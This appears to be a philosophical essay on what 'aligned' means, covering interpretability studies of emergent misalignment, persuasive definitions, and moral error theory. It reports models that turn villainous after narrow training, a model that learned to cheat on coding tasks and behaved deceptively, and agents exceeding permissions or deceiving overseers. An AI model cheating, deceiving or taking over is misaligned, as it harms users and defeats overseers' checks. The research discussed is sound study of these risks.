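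If "human values" just means the values that people actually hold, an observer who doesn't share those values can still write a descriptive report on whether an AI is aligned with them. But like Williams's anthropologist, the observer has to imagine those people's outlook to predict their verdicts. McDowell's argument, if it works, shows that a complete outsider couldn't write that report, but it doesn't show that the report would express approval.

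### Patterns inside misaligned models

A computer program that sorts behaviour into "aligned" and "misaligned" presumably admires nothing, so it looks like an outsider. Yet it can label new cases. Studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, suggest that such a program might even be able to use a simple pattern to do so.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They identified the features that became more active after this training, then artificially strengthened the 1,000 most promising to see which made the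 original model misbehave.

The strongest of these responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature alone was enough to distinguish all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

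Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, which Wang and colleagues summarise. They averaged a model's internal activity over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. The result is a direction in the space of possible internal states. Shifting an aligned model's activity in this direction made the model misaligned. Removing the direction from the activity of many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

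The subtraction produces a direction for any way of sorting answers into two piles, even by length, so finding one proves little. It is more interesting that changing the activity changes the behaviour, and that a direction found in one model works in others. Even then, the direction may represent more than misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) applied the same method to 50 pairs of answers in each of three retrained versions of a small model. They warn that the result may also reflect differences in content or style, so they don't treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

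Researchers also disagree about how stable these patterns are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, differences in the length of the training responses largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once.

### Whether a classifier is an outsider

None of these researchers was testing McDowell's argument, and they draw no conclusions about it. Their results might seem to show that he was wrong, because a classifier could label new models correctly by measuring the toxic persona feature, without any understanding of good and evil.

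But Wang and colleagues used another copy of GPT-4o to decide which models were misaligned. They instructed it to rate "how evil the model is" from 1 to 5, and counted ratings of 4 and 5 as misaligned. The instructions also settled some debatable cases. A model that wishes for power when a user asks for its deepest wish doesn't count as evil unless it endorses harmful means or ends, but a model that brings up world domination when asked about dinner guests does. A classifier trained on these ratings learns this grader's standard for misalignment. Another grader may apply a different standard, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for emergent misalignment shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers.

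Hare would point out, fairly, that his outsider also learns from other people's verdicts, since McDowell allows the outsider to watch the community for as long as he likes. So evaluative labels don't by themselves disqualify the classifier. But they do show that a pattern can be learnable without being free of evaluation, because it may be a pattern in what evaluators condemn. For example, a program that learned to predict a parish council's verdicts on chastity might have found a pattern in the council's prejudices.

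The classifier doesn't qualify as McDowell's outsider because it reads the internal states of a language model that learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who share the outlook. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that cause misalignment in four other models, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A classifier that relies on such features resembles an anthropologist who has read all of a community's novels, whereas McDowell's outsider can't make sense of them.

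A method that uses no verdicts on a model's answers may still depend on evaluation. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a model process identical answers twice, once with the speaker described beforehand as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions. Blocking them throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour being trained. Nobody had to sort the answers to find these directions, but "reckless" is a thick word, both descriptive and evaluative, and the model could respond to it only because it had learned how people use it.

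A defender of separability could better reply that the toxic persona feature exists whatever anyone thinks of it. The sparse autoencoder received no labels for good and bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the data from the harmful training, without the questions designed to reveal misalignment, this feature still came 58th. Perhaps "misaligned" will turn out to apply to whatever has an internal state like this, as "water" turned out to apply to H₂O. An outsider could then use the word correctly by taking measurements.

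The evidence so far doesn't support so neat a match. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did. The cleaning agent that tips over its bin is misaligned with its engineers, but there is no reason to think it has anything like a toxic persona. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It scored zero for misalignment, yet the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a version that didn't cheat. Either this activity was a false alarm, or it reflected something the grader missed. The researchers favour the second explanation, because the model was also more deceptive in other tests. That is sensible, but it relies on their judgement that deception belongs with the other misaligned behaviour. The feature's activity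 couldn't establish that, so it doesn't give McDowell's outsider a way to recognise their own mistakes, which was half of their task.

A fairer test would use a classifier that had never processed human writing. Researchers could give it only records of which files an agent opened, what it deleted and which computers it contacted, along with people's verdicts on some cases. It would probably learn to recognise agents that exceed their permissions. If it could also learn from such records to recognise manipulation in kinds of work it had never seen, that would be strong evidence against McDowell's second premise.

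## Persuasive definitions of alignment

An engineer who wants a neutral word tries to keep the description in "aligned" and drop the approval. A speaker can also keep the approval and attach it to a different description. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson analysed this move in a 1938 essay and called it a *persuasive definition*.

### "True" culture

Stevenson imagines a community where "cultured" at first meant only widely read and familiar with the arts. People came to admire these qualities, so "cultured" became a compliment. They then began to use it for anyone they admired for similar reasons, until nobody was sure whether a cultured person had to know about art. Someone who values imagination more than knowledge of the arts then announces that the *true* meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity, though nobody had used the word that way before. He wants people to admire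 the imaginative more and the merely well read less, and he tries to achieve this by changing whom the compliment applies to.

ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from a French linguistics laboratory, quotes a fuller statement of Stevenson's account, which comes to four conditions:

1. The word is familiar, and it both describes things and arouses strong feelings about them.
2. The definition changes what the word describes, usually by making it more precise within the limits of its ordinary vagueness.
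3. The feelings stay much the same.
4. The speaker uses the definition, knowingly or not, to redirect people's attitudes.

Many definitions influence attitudes without being persuasive in this sense. A biologist who coins a term suggests that the thing she has named is worth studying. Stevenson doesn't count her definition as persuasive if she mainly wants to classify, appeals to nothing stronger than curiosity, and doesn't imply that hers is the only legitimate classification. He also excludes cases where attitudes changed before the use of the word did. In the 1930s people began to use "fascist" as an insult because events in Germany had already outraged them.

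Stevenson, an emotivist, thought that moral language mainly expresses and influences attitudes. But Aberdein (1997) points out in *Persuasive Definition* that we can recognise persuasive definitions without accepting this theory. We need only accept that words have a *tone*, meaning favourable or unfavourable associations that don't affect whether a sentence is true. Stevenson takes one example from the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, in which a builder sells houses as "homes" before anybody has lived in them. "Home" sounds warmer than "house", even though a home can be miserable.

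People could give "aligned" a persuasive definition even if it were a purely descriptive word with pleasant associations. Finding such definitions would therefore show that people want to make use of those associations, but not that approval is part of the word's meaning.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, used to call its subject "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger, a longtime staff member, recalls that MIRI coordinated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "AI alignment", largely because it wanted a term that sounded more neutral. A more "generic and low-content word" seemed better because "Friendly" made people think the whole problem was to give a machine good values, whereas MIRI also meant making powerful systems safe and possible to aim.

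This change was not a persuasive definition, because MIRI kept the same subject and replaced a warm word with a neutral one, the opposite of what Bloomfield's builder did.

MIRI's early definition of the neutral-sounding word "aligned" was already evaluative. Christiano traces MIRI's use of the word to a 2014 document, which called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. "Beneficial" is an evaluative word. The long and short forms also appear in the same sentence, so years of careless use are not the only reason "aligned" lost its second term, "human interests".

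Christiano at first called his problem "AI control", after the "control problem" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and used "alignment" for the problem of building systems that share human values. Some people disliked "control". In 2017, after an email discussion in which Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" as a replacement, Christiano began to use it for the problem of getting a system to try to do what its operator wants. He later thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger intended. The old and new terms differ slightly in what they cover, since locking a hostile system in a secure box controls it but does not align it.

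Bensinger says that MIRI failed to coordinate with Russell on a meaning, and that the result was a "messy patchwork" of definitions. On these accounts, nobody was trying to exploit the word's tone. But by 2018, many researchers were using "alignment" for the problem they considered most urgent, so they had a reason to care about which problems the word covered.

### An argument about priorities

In the comments on Christiano's 2018 definition, Rohin Shah praised it for separating an AI system's motivation from its competence. Wei Dai agreed that the separation was useful, but objected that it moved some problems he thought crucial out of "alignment" and into "competence", and so implied that they mattered less. These included helping people to understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. Dai said that even when everybody knew which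 definition he was using, using it made him feel that he was implicitly accepting Christiano's view of what to work on first.

Christiano conceded part of this. He said he shouldn't have written that he liked broader definitions less because they included "much less urgent" problems. He thought it was "bad to use a definitional move" to raise or lower the priority of research. He still wanted to discuss the problems separately, and added that it wasn't obvious to him that alignment in his sense was the most important.

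He also criticized the other side. "Alignment" suggests pointing a machine in a direction. He said that people who name a field "alignment" and then define it as whatever is important smuggle in the idea that pointing the machine is the important thing. In a later discussion he objected that if alignment research includes everything that helps AI produce good outcomes, almost anyone can claim to be doing it. Someone who makes models more capable could claim it if more capable models would do more good.

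By Stevenson's standards, most of what Christiano wrote isn't persuasive definition. He called the broader definition defensible and didn't insist on reserving the word for his own problem, so he never implied that his was the only legitimate classification. His remark about urgency comes closer to persuasive definition. If people already believe that "alignment" is urgent, a definition that leaves out Dai's problems may lead them to think those problems can wait, whatever Christiano intended.

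Dai's preferred definition needs the same scrutiny. He argued that MIRI had used "alignment" in the broad sense first and that its usage should have priority. In one of Stevenson's examples, A says that a friend lacks culture because he is poorly educated, and B answers that the friend's imagination shows a far deeper culture. Stevenson says B is trying to redirect A's attitude. ICAR objects that A is doing the same to B, since A relies on a traditional definition that excludes the friend. An older definition of "alignment" can likewise favour some people's research over others', even though nobody has changed it.

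### Theories hidden in the word

Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, drew on internal writings by Tushita Jha to argue that people use "the alignment problem" for at least six different problems. These are preventing AI agents from taking over, making a system's reasoning intelligible, getting a system to perform tasks as specified, protecting human agency, teaching advanced systems what people value, and ensuring that AI has good long-run effects on society. Anyone who calls one of these *the* alignment problem assumes something about how it relates to the other five, and the word makes that assumption hard to notice.

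Grietzer's main example is what he calls the Berkeley Model, after a research group at the University of California. On this model, an advanced AI agent either has human values or is motivated to take over, and people call the first kind "aligned" and the second "unaligned". If these are the only possibilities, teaching machines human values will prevent a takeover and more or less guarantee a good future. Grietzer doubts both claims. People can treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends care about, so a machine might not need a complete account of human values to be safe. A machine could also understand those values perfectly without caring about them.

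This fault differs from the one Stevenson described because the Berkeley Model is a theory about what AI systems will be like, which evidence could show to be false, whereas no evidence could show that culture is "really" imagination. The two faults can occur together, though. Grietzer notes that many mainstream researchers regard making models more reliable at their tasks as alignment work, while many people who worry about an AI takeover dismiss it as ordinary product development with a safety label. The two groups disagree about the factual question of whether reliability helps to prevent a takeover, and also about who deserves the credit that comes with the label.

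### Three competing ideals

Jha and colleagues later reduced the variety to three ideals. Task Reliability concerns skilful performance, and Social Judiciousness concerns effects on society. Under the third, Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for "undesirable effects in the real world". They argue that these ideals compete, for example in efforts to stop language models from making false statements.

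| Ideal | What is supposed to match | What it should match | Effect of fewer false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that researchers can measure | Developers' intentions | Better, since the model does its tasks more accurately |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | An outside standard, such as fairness | Better, since the model spreads less misinformation |
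| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of very powerful future systems | Goals that don't involve taking over | Possibly worse, since a system that understands its situation better could deceive its overseers more effectively |

They conclude that no single ideal could unify the three, any more than something could be both red all over and green all over. This conclusion is too strong. A heavier car protects its passengers better but uses more fuel, and a buyer can still want a car that is reasonably safe and reasonably economical. The example of false statements shows only that researchers sometimes have to trade one ideal against another.

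The definition matters because a government that funds "alignment" may pay for work that one group of researchers considers useless or even harmful. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without distinguishing the three ideals. An auditor could therefore test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the public is mainly worried about discrimination, or the other way round.

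People who prefer different ideals of alignment don't necessarily have different values. Almost nobody wants machines to take over, so researchers who neglect Takeover Avoidance mostly do so because they think a takeover is unlikely. As with the Berkeley Model, part of the disagreement over the word "alignment" is about facts.

### Whether the confusion makes AI seem safer

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by the AI researcher David Krueger, criticizes the word's effect on the public. He says researchers introduced "alignment" for the hard problem of building a system that people could safely trust with power. GPT-3, the later forerunner of ChatGPT, could translate fruit names into French if a user typed the start of a bilingual list, but it didn't follow instructions. The techniques that turned such models into convenient products became known as alignment techniques, and "alignment"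 came to mean getting a model to do what people want, whereas the original problem was getting it to *want* to do so.

Krueger lists several confusions that followed, all of which, he says, make the situation seem better than it is. People who call a model aligned may mean only that it seems so to them, although nobody has a reliable way to check. They don't specify how aligned it is, even though every model misbehaves sometimes. They treat success with a tool that waits for instructions as success with an agent that acts on its own initiative, and they suggest that present methods will work on far more intelligent systems. They also assume that solving the technical problem would be enough to prevent disaster, although someone would still have to decide whose values the machines should serve.

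His list supports that claim, but confusion about "misaligned" may sometimes have the opposite effect and cause needless alarm. Under Task Reliability, a model that invents a quotation is misaligned. A newspaper reader who knows the word from stories about machines taking over might then think the model was plotting something. METR's phrase "misalignment incident" covers both cheating on a test and attacking another company.

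Krueger's charge is strongest when companies describe their own products. A company chooses when to use "aligned" in an announcement, and it has no reason to correct a customer who takes the word to mean more than the company's tests could show. This doesn't require a persuasive definition. If the company uses one established sense of the word and customers understand another, the company still benefits from the word's favorable tone.

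### Nelson's "thick alignment"

Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, openly proposed a different meaning of alignment in a 2023 Oxford lecture. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she called the usual approach "much too narrow" and recommended "thick alignment" instead. Thin alignment focuses on the technical task of encoding values in a system, while thick alignment also considers where people use the system, their incentives, the power relations among them and what the technology means to them. Nelson wanted the people affected to help decide what AI should be for, and she denied that anyone can use these technologies in a value-neutral way.

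Nelson took "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who had borrowed the phrase "thick description" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a boy might record only that his right eyelid closed quickly. A thick description would explain that he was winking at a friend to make fun of a teacher, but it needn't praise or condemn him. This sense of "thick" has little to do with thick concepts such as "cruel" and "courageous", so Nelson was not claiming that "aligned" is a thick concept, and her proposal is no evidence that it is.

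Nelson also changes what kind of thing alignment is, defining thick alignment as ways of analysing AI systems that "both reflect and constitute human values". A research team can practise thick alignment, but it's unclear from the definition what it would mean for a model to be thickly aligned. A city council could use her approach to get a far better study of its policing software and still have to decide which findings would justify calling the software aligned.

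Her proposal resembles the speech about true culture in some ways. "Thin" sounds like a criticism, and she wants to direct attention and effort towards work she thinks people neglect. But she didn't claim to have found what "alignment" had meant all along. She gave her version its own name and explained what was wrong with the old one, so her audience knew she was proposing a change.

### When a new definition is legitimate

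Stevenson didn't think persuasive definitions were always objectionable, and Aberdein looks for a test that identifies the bad ones. He begins with a proposal by the philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson. Most disputed words have clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases. Burgess-Jackson allows a speaker to settle borderline cases if a theory supports doing so, but not to turn a clear case into a clear non-case or the reverse.

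Aberdein objects that the theory may have made the cases borderline. Nobody would have doubted that a click-maximising recommender harms some of its users. But if its makers publish a theory on which alignment means maximising clicks, they can say that experts now disagree about whether the recommender is aligned, then settle the question in their own favour. The test would also exclude some harmless definitions. Gandhi reportedly defined victory as an outcome in which the defeated don't hate the victor. Many clear victories fail that condition, but his remark was a thoughtful challenge rather than a trick.

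Aberdein's own test concerns how the speaker treats the audience. The speaker must make clear that the definition depends on a theory, defend that theory and explain why the old word should take the new meaning. The listener needn't agree but must be able to recognise what the speaker is doing. An aphorism like Gandhi's needs little defence, but a definition needs much more if someone will base a serious decision on it.

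The "certified aligned" label on the recommender's website fails this test, even if the company has published its target. A parent choosing a site for her children doesn't know that "aligned" has a special meaning there, and she has no reason to look for one. The same definition could be acceptable in a contract between the company and an engineering firm, because both parties would have read it.

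Aberdein also wants a new definition to preserve some core of the old meaning. Copernicus and his opponents defined "planet" differently, but they could point to the same lights in the sky. For "aligned", the obvious core is that one thing matches another. Christiano's definition keeps this core, but the dictator's system fits the core as well as any other system does. The core is therefore too slight to settle the argument over what an AI system should match.

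Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give an example of an open redefinition, though of the related term "AI safety". They practise *conceptual engineering*, which means assessing people's concepts and trying to improve them. They observe that many researchers describe AI safety as the prevention of harm from AI, but in practice treat work on bias and privacy as marginal and reserve the name for work on future catastrophes. They propose taking the description seriously, so that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI systems.

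They say the definition should explain what the field's central research programmes have in common and help reduce the harm that AI causes. Any reduction in harm would be indirect, because a definition affects which projects get money and which experts policymakers consult. They want researchers on social harms to be part of those conversations.

This definition meets all of Stevenson's conditions, since "safety" has a strongly favourable tone and Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to change what people fund and whom they listen to. It also passes Aberdein's test, because they state both aims and give their reasons. A critic can share those aims and still reject the definition. For example, she can argue that it would lead to more harm because a broader field would neglect unlikely but enormous disasters. Someone who had quietly started to use "AI safety" in the broader sense would have been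 harder to answer. Dai's objection was also easier to make because Christiano had written down his view about urgency.

Readers of the paper know that its definition is a proposal, but people tend to forget this as the definition is reused. An official who later finds it in a funding call, for example, may take it for a statement of what "AI safety" means. Definitions produced by Carnap's method of explication, which Schwartz recommends for "disease", can be misread in the same way.

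### What to do about the word

One remedy is to name the principal. "Aligned with its operator" sounds much less favourable than "aligned", and it prevents a company from claiming credit for serving the public when it tested only for obedience. But it doesn't address most of Krueger's list. Someone who says that a model is aligned with its operator may still mean only that it seems to be, and may leave out how often it misbehaves.

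Jha and colleagues recommend more specific terms. Bensinger, who says he has given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" in the same way, also asks people to specify intent or outcome alignment when the difference matters. Specific terms work well among specialists but less well with the general public, because people drop qualifiers, as MIRI did in its 2014 definition. A qualified term can also hide an evaluation. Jha and colleagues suggest "Preference Alignment" for a system whose preferences are "desirable" by some normative standard, so a reader would still have to ask which standard.

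The most drastic remedy is to stop using the word. In one online discussion, a participant complained that "alignment" was the natural word for a system that really has good intentions, but other researchers were using it for systems that merely couldn't get away with serious harm. Bensinger replied that "well-intentioned" and "benevolent" were clearer words for that, and that "aligned" suggested to him two countries whose interests coincide for a time. Both would have been easier to understand if they had used a plainer word for what they meant.

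Finding a new name for the whole field would be harder. One reader of Grietzer's essay suggested the deliberately clumsy "AInotkilleveryoneism" for the effort to prevent a takeover, and someone replied that journalists would then take the field less seriously. A second reader defended "alignment" as a broad label that, like "ethics", is useful even though it covers many subjects. MIRI chose "alignment" because it sounded neutral, but companies now use it to sell software, and a replacement would probably acquire connotations of its own too.

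Researchers can probably keep using "aligned" if they name the principal and add a qualifier, since their readers will ask if something is missing. In advertising, a plain description that customers can check would be better, such as OpenAI's statement that its cybersecurity model stays within the scope researchers set.

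## What alignment claims amount to if there are no moral facts

A developer who says that her chatbot is "correctly aligned" may mean that it pursues the target she set for it. She may also mean that she set the right target. If she means that the target was morally right, and moral error theory is correct, her claim is untrue, however well the chatbot behaves.

In *After Metaethics*, McPherson and Plunkett (2025) compare error theorists with atheists. An atheist thinks that believers are trying to describe something real when they talk about God, but that no God exists. An error theorist thinks that people who call torture wrong are likewise trying to describe a moral fact, but that there are no moral facts.

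J. L. Mackie gave the theory its name in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that calling stealing wrong implies that everyone has a reason not to steal, even a thief whom stealing would suit. *The error in the error theory* (2008) quotes his description of this demand as "absolute, not contingent upon any desire or preference or policy or choice". Mackie believed that nothing has such authority. A fact that gave the thief a reason to stop, whatever he wanted, would be unlike anything else we know of, and it is hard to see how anyone could detect it. As Ridge (2020) explains in *Reinventing Ethics*, Mackie also thought that people mistake their own feelings for features of the world, which would account for much of the moral disagreement between societies.

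### Sheepdog trials and published targets

Mackie accepted some evaluations, such as grading apples and awarding prizes at sheepdog trials, where the judges apply agreed standards. Suppose the judges deduct points whenever a dog lets a sheep stray, and Fly loses 8 points while Moss loses 15. They award the prize correctly if they give it to Fly. A spectator who thinks the contest is ridiculous can agree that the award is correct, and the result gives him no reason to train a dog. Mackie allowed such evaluations in morality too. An observer can report that a man's conduct meets his village's moral standards without supposing that anyone has to care about them.

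"Correctly aligned" can work the same way. If a developer publishes a target and a tester finds that the model pursues it in the situations the target covers, the model is correctly aligned by that target. This is a *standard-relative evaluation*, like calling a worn thumbscrew a poor one. It would be just as true if the target were silly or wicked, so the dictator's engineers could call his system correctly aligned.

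Such a standard can apply to people who reject it. The error theorist Richard Joyce gives the example of a reluctant gladiator, who can break a rule of the arena but may have no reason to regret it. Joyce calls requirements of this sort "weak" categorical imperatives and accepts that they exist. He rejects only "strong" ones, which would give people a reason to comply regardless of what they wanted. A rule that a coding agent must stay within its permissions could be weak in this sense, and the agent could break it even if there were no moral facts.

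Philosophers disagree about whether Mackie himself thought that all moral claims were untrue. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, takes him to deny that moral properties exist. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts 46 places where Mackie says that there are no *objective* values, and finds none where he says that there are no *moral* values. Berker concludes that Mackie believed in moral values that depend on people's concerns, though he admits that the sheepdog passage fits this reading less well than he would like. If the view Berker attributes to Mackie is correct, a system could even be "aligned with what is right". Only the stronger view now called error theory, that all moral claims are untrue, threatens such claims about AI.

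### Four ways to convey an evaluation

The absence of moral facts makes a claim untrue only if the claim depends on such facts. Kalf (2013), in *Moral Error Theory*, asks what kind of dependence this must be and requires a "non-negotiable" commitment, meaning one that speakers can't deny without changing the subject. The table shows how the main possibilities apply to "aligned". In every row except the top one, the word is assumed to convey a moral evaluation of the kind error theorists reject. The top row is included for comparison and assumes no such evaluation.

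| How "aligned" is related to the moral evaluation | "The system is aligned" | "The system is not aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, because the word is descriptive or relative to a standard | True or false, depending on the system | True or false, depending on the system |
| Entails it | False | True of every system |
| Presupposes it | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Only suggests it | Can be true, but may mislead | Can be true, but may mislead |

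If calling a system "aligned" entails a favorable moral evaluation, error theory implies that no system is aligned, including one that nurses the sick patiently and honestly. "Not aligned" is then true of that system only in the way that "not blessed by Zeus" is, and implies no fault in it.

The result is different if "aligned" presupposes that there are moral facts. "The mayor of Atlantis is tall" presupposes that Atlantis has a mayor, and many philosophers would say that the sentence is neither true nor false, because there is no mayor to describe. Likewise, if there are no moral facts, a tester who says a system is aligned and a tester who says it isn't have both said something that is neither true nor false.

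The problem is less serious if "aligned" only suggests approval. An error theorist can then use the word truthfully, though she might avoid it in an advertisement, because customers would think she was vouching for the system's morals. Kalf sets aside conversational suggestions because speakers can cancel them, and error theory needs a commitment that speakers can't cancel.

Kalf thinks that presupposition could support an error theory, but he prefers a kind of entailment that comes from the nature of a thing rather than its concept. "This is water" entails "This is H₂O" because water is H₂O, although people used the word competently for centuries without knowing that. This possibility matters for "aligned" because tests of what speakers can take back would not detect such an entailment. Someone in 1700 could have denied that water was a compound without seeming to contradict himself.

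Still, "aligned with its operator" doesn't seem to carry a hidden commitment of this kind. If alignment is a match between what a system tries to do and what its operator wants, it could exist even if there were no moral facts. The commitment is more plausible when a speaker uses "aligned" to mean "having morally acceptable aims".

*The error in the error theory* is more optimistic. It argues that a false assumption doesn't make a claim untrue just because everyone who makes the claim shares it. Before Lavoisier, almost everybody believed that water was an element, yet people who said there was water in the well were often right. Error theorists would have to show that anybody who dropped the assumption would be talking about something else. That looks false for "aligned". The foreign official who dreads the dictator's system calls it aligned without assuming that anyone ought to welcome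 it, and her colleagues don't think she is talking about something else.

### Is every system aligned, or none?

Error theorists have trouble with moral permission, and the same trouble arises for "aligned". If nothing is morally wrong, everything seems to be morally permitted. But permission is also a moral status, so it seems that nothing is permitted either.

Suppose one laboratory defines an aligned system as one with no morally unacceptable aims, and another defines it as one whose aims are all morally acceptable. Most people would hardly notice the difference, but if there are no moral facts, every system, including the dictator's, meets the first definition, and no system with any aims meets the second.

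*Defending the Kratzerian presuppositional error theory* (2021) offers a solution for moral permission, based on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of words like "must" and "may". On her account, such words depend on a ranking of possibilities by some standard. For "You must castle now", the standard might be the player's chance of winning, and the advice is correct if she castles in all the highest-ranked possibilities. The paper proposes that ordinary moral talk presupposes a ranking that is undefined, so no sentence about what is morally forbidden or permitted is true. If the laboratories' definitions rely on the same ranking, neither is true of any system, which at least removes the contradiction.

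Most engineers don't face this problem, because when they call a system "misaligned", they are probably making a non-moral evaluation of the kind Mackie accepted, if they are evaluating it at all. Speakers risk saying something untrue when they call an AI "aligned" without saying with whom, and expect hearers to understand "aligned with what is morally right".

An error theorist doesn't need to invent a new word to avoid that risk. Ridge, developing an interpretation by Victor Moberger, thinks that Mackie wanted to prune moral language rather than replace it. Ridge uses the example of "lucky". Some gamblers use the word for a power, which nobody has, that makes a person likely to win again tomorrow. Others mean only that the person has done better than anyone could have expected, which is true of plenty of people. We can drop the gamblers' use and keep the harmless one. "Aligned" is easier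 to prune than "good", because people who build AI systems already commonly use it in a harmless way, with a named principal or a published target.

### Alignment as a companion in guilt

Some philosophers answer error theorists by pointing to other facts that would have to go if moral facts went. Terence Cuneo's example is reasons for belief. Fossils seem to give everybody a reason to believe in evolution, including people who would rather not. If nothing can give us reasons independently of what we want, fossils can't, and there is also no reason to believe error theory. This is a *companions-in-guilt* argument, because it defends moral facts by showing that respectable facts are just as suspect. Someone might try the same with alignment:

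1. Some claims that an AI system is correctly aligned are true.
2. Such claims are irreducibly normative, meaning that they imply a reason or requirement that doesn't depend on what anybody wants or on a standard that people happen to have adopted.
3. So some irreducibly normative claims are true.
4. So any general argument against irreducibly normative facts must contain a mistake.

The reasoning is valid. Engineers may find it attractive, because they are more confident that some systems pass their tests than they are in any philosophical theory.

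But the descriptive reading of "aligned" rules out premise 2. If a system counts as aligned because it is trying to do what Nadia wants, the claim that it is aligned is about Nadia and the system, and doesn't imply that anyone has a reason to do anything. The standard-relative reading also rules out premise 2, because the requirement it involves comes from the published target, just as the requirement not to let sheep stray comes from the rules of the trial. Working out what Nadia wants may require standards of rationality, but this doesn't support premise 2, because an observer can use those standards without holding that anybody ought to meet them.

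An error theorist might instead accept premise 2, perhaps because the way companies talk has convinced her that "correctly aligned" implies a reason for everyone to welcome the system. She can then deny premise 1 without saying that no system ever does what its designers specified, which would sound absurd. She can agree with every test result and deny only that everyone has a reason to welcome the system.

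The argument seems persuasive because "correctly aligned" changes meaning between the premises. Premise 1 is obvious if the phrase means that a system meets its target, and premise 2 is plausible if it means that the system has the aims it morally ought to have. If a defender uses the moral meaning in both, premise 1 becomes an ordinary moral claim about a machine, and anyone who accepts it has already rejected error theory.

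Cuneo's own argument is harder to dismiss, because error theorists want people to believe their theory on the evidence. Jonas Olson accepts that there are no irreducibly normative reasons for belief, but says there can still be good evidence that error theory is true. Christopher Cowie denies that judgements about evidence have the commitment that, according to error theorists, makes moral judgements false. Kalf argues that some norms do apply to people whatever they want, because these norms have a basis in the natural world, but that moral norms of this kind have no such basis. Error theorists need one of these replies for claims about evidence but not for claims about alignment, since an engineer who gives up on irreducible correctness can go on testing exactly as before.

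Engineers do say things like "These results give everyone a reason to believe that the model is misaligned," and perhaps this claim is irreducibly normative. But it is a claim about evidence, so an argument based on it is Cuneo's argument with a different example. "These results give everyone a reason to believe that the water contains arsenic" would serve just as well.

### Whether intent alignment makes metaethics unnecessary

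Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Christiano's definition of alignment mentions only what an operator wants, so AI developers might hope to do without metaethics. Some people go further and suggest that an intent-aligned system could do the philosophy for us.

Suppose a well-meaning user gives an extremely capable system one command: do as much moral good as you can. She knows that her ideas about morality are incomplete. She doesn't intend the system to favour her friends, or to go along with her if power corrupts her. A system that tries to do what she intended will take all this into account, so nobody has to settle what goodness is before building the system.

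The suggestion is right about building and testing. Moral realists and error theorists mean the same thing when they ask whether a system is trying to carry out the user's command, and they could run the same experiments to find out. The suggestion is also right that people can intend something they can't define. For example, most people who ask a doctor to make them healthy have no theory of health.

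The command itself is more of a problem. If error theory is true, the user may have asked for something that doesn't exist, and the system has to work out what she would want instead. McPherson and Plunkett describe three proposals error theorists make about moral language: abandon it, keep it despite the error, or reform or replace it. The user might want the system to drop the command, to carry on as if there were moral facts, or to pursue a substitute, such as whatever people would agree to after a long discussion. These options could lead to very different futures, and what she had in mind when she gave the command may not favour any of them. She could choose in advance, but then she would be doing some of the metaethics herself. The problem disappears only if "moral good" was her shorthand for things she wanted anyway, such as people being healthy and free.

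R. M. Hare doubted that objective values would make any difference. He imagined two worlds where people care about the same things, but only one world contains objective values, and asked how the worlds differed. Mackie replied that people in the world with objective values could come to care about something just by finding something out, while people in the other would have to develop a new feeling. If there are objective values, then, a machine much better than we are at finding things out might discover what is worth caring about. If there are none, it could only help us to develop new concerns, and that help may be hard to distinguish from manipulation.

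Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, describe a similar choice for engineers who want a machine to make moral judgements. A realist might hope to build a "moral microscope", which detects moral facts that people miss. Someone who thinks there are no such facts can only build something like a weather model, which predicts or imitates human judgements. Frank and Klincewicz observe that the weather model suits every metaethical theory, so engineers who choose it can put off the philosophical question. But a user who tells a system to do what is *really* good, whatever people think, is asking for the microscope. Lu (2026) says in *Meta-ethics and AI* that current language models can't work out for themselves which moral principles they should follow, and that systems able to do so would raise new metaethical questions.

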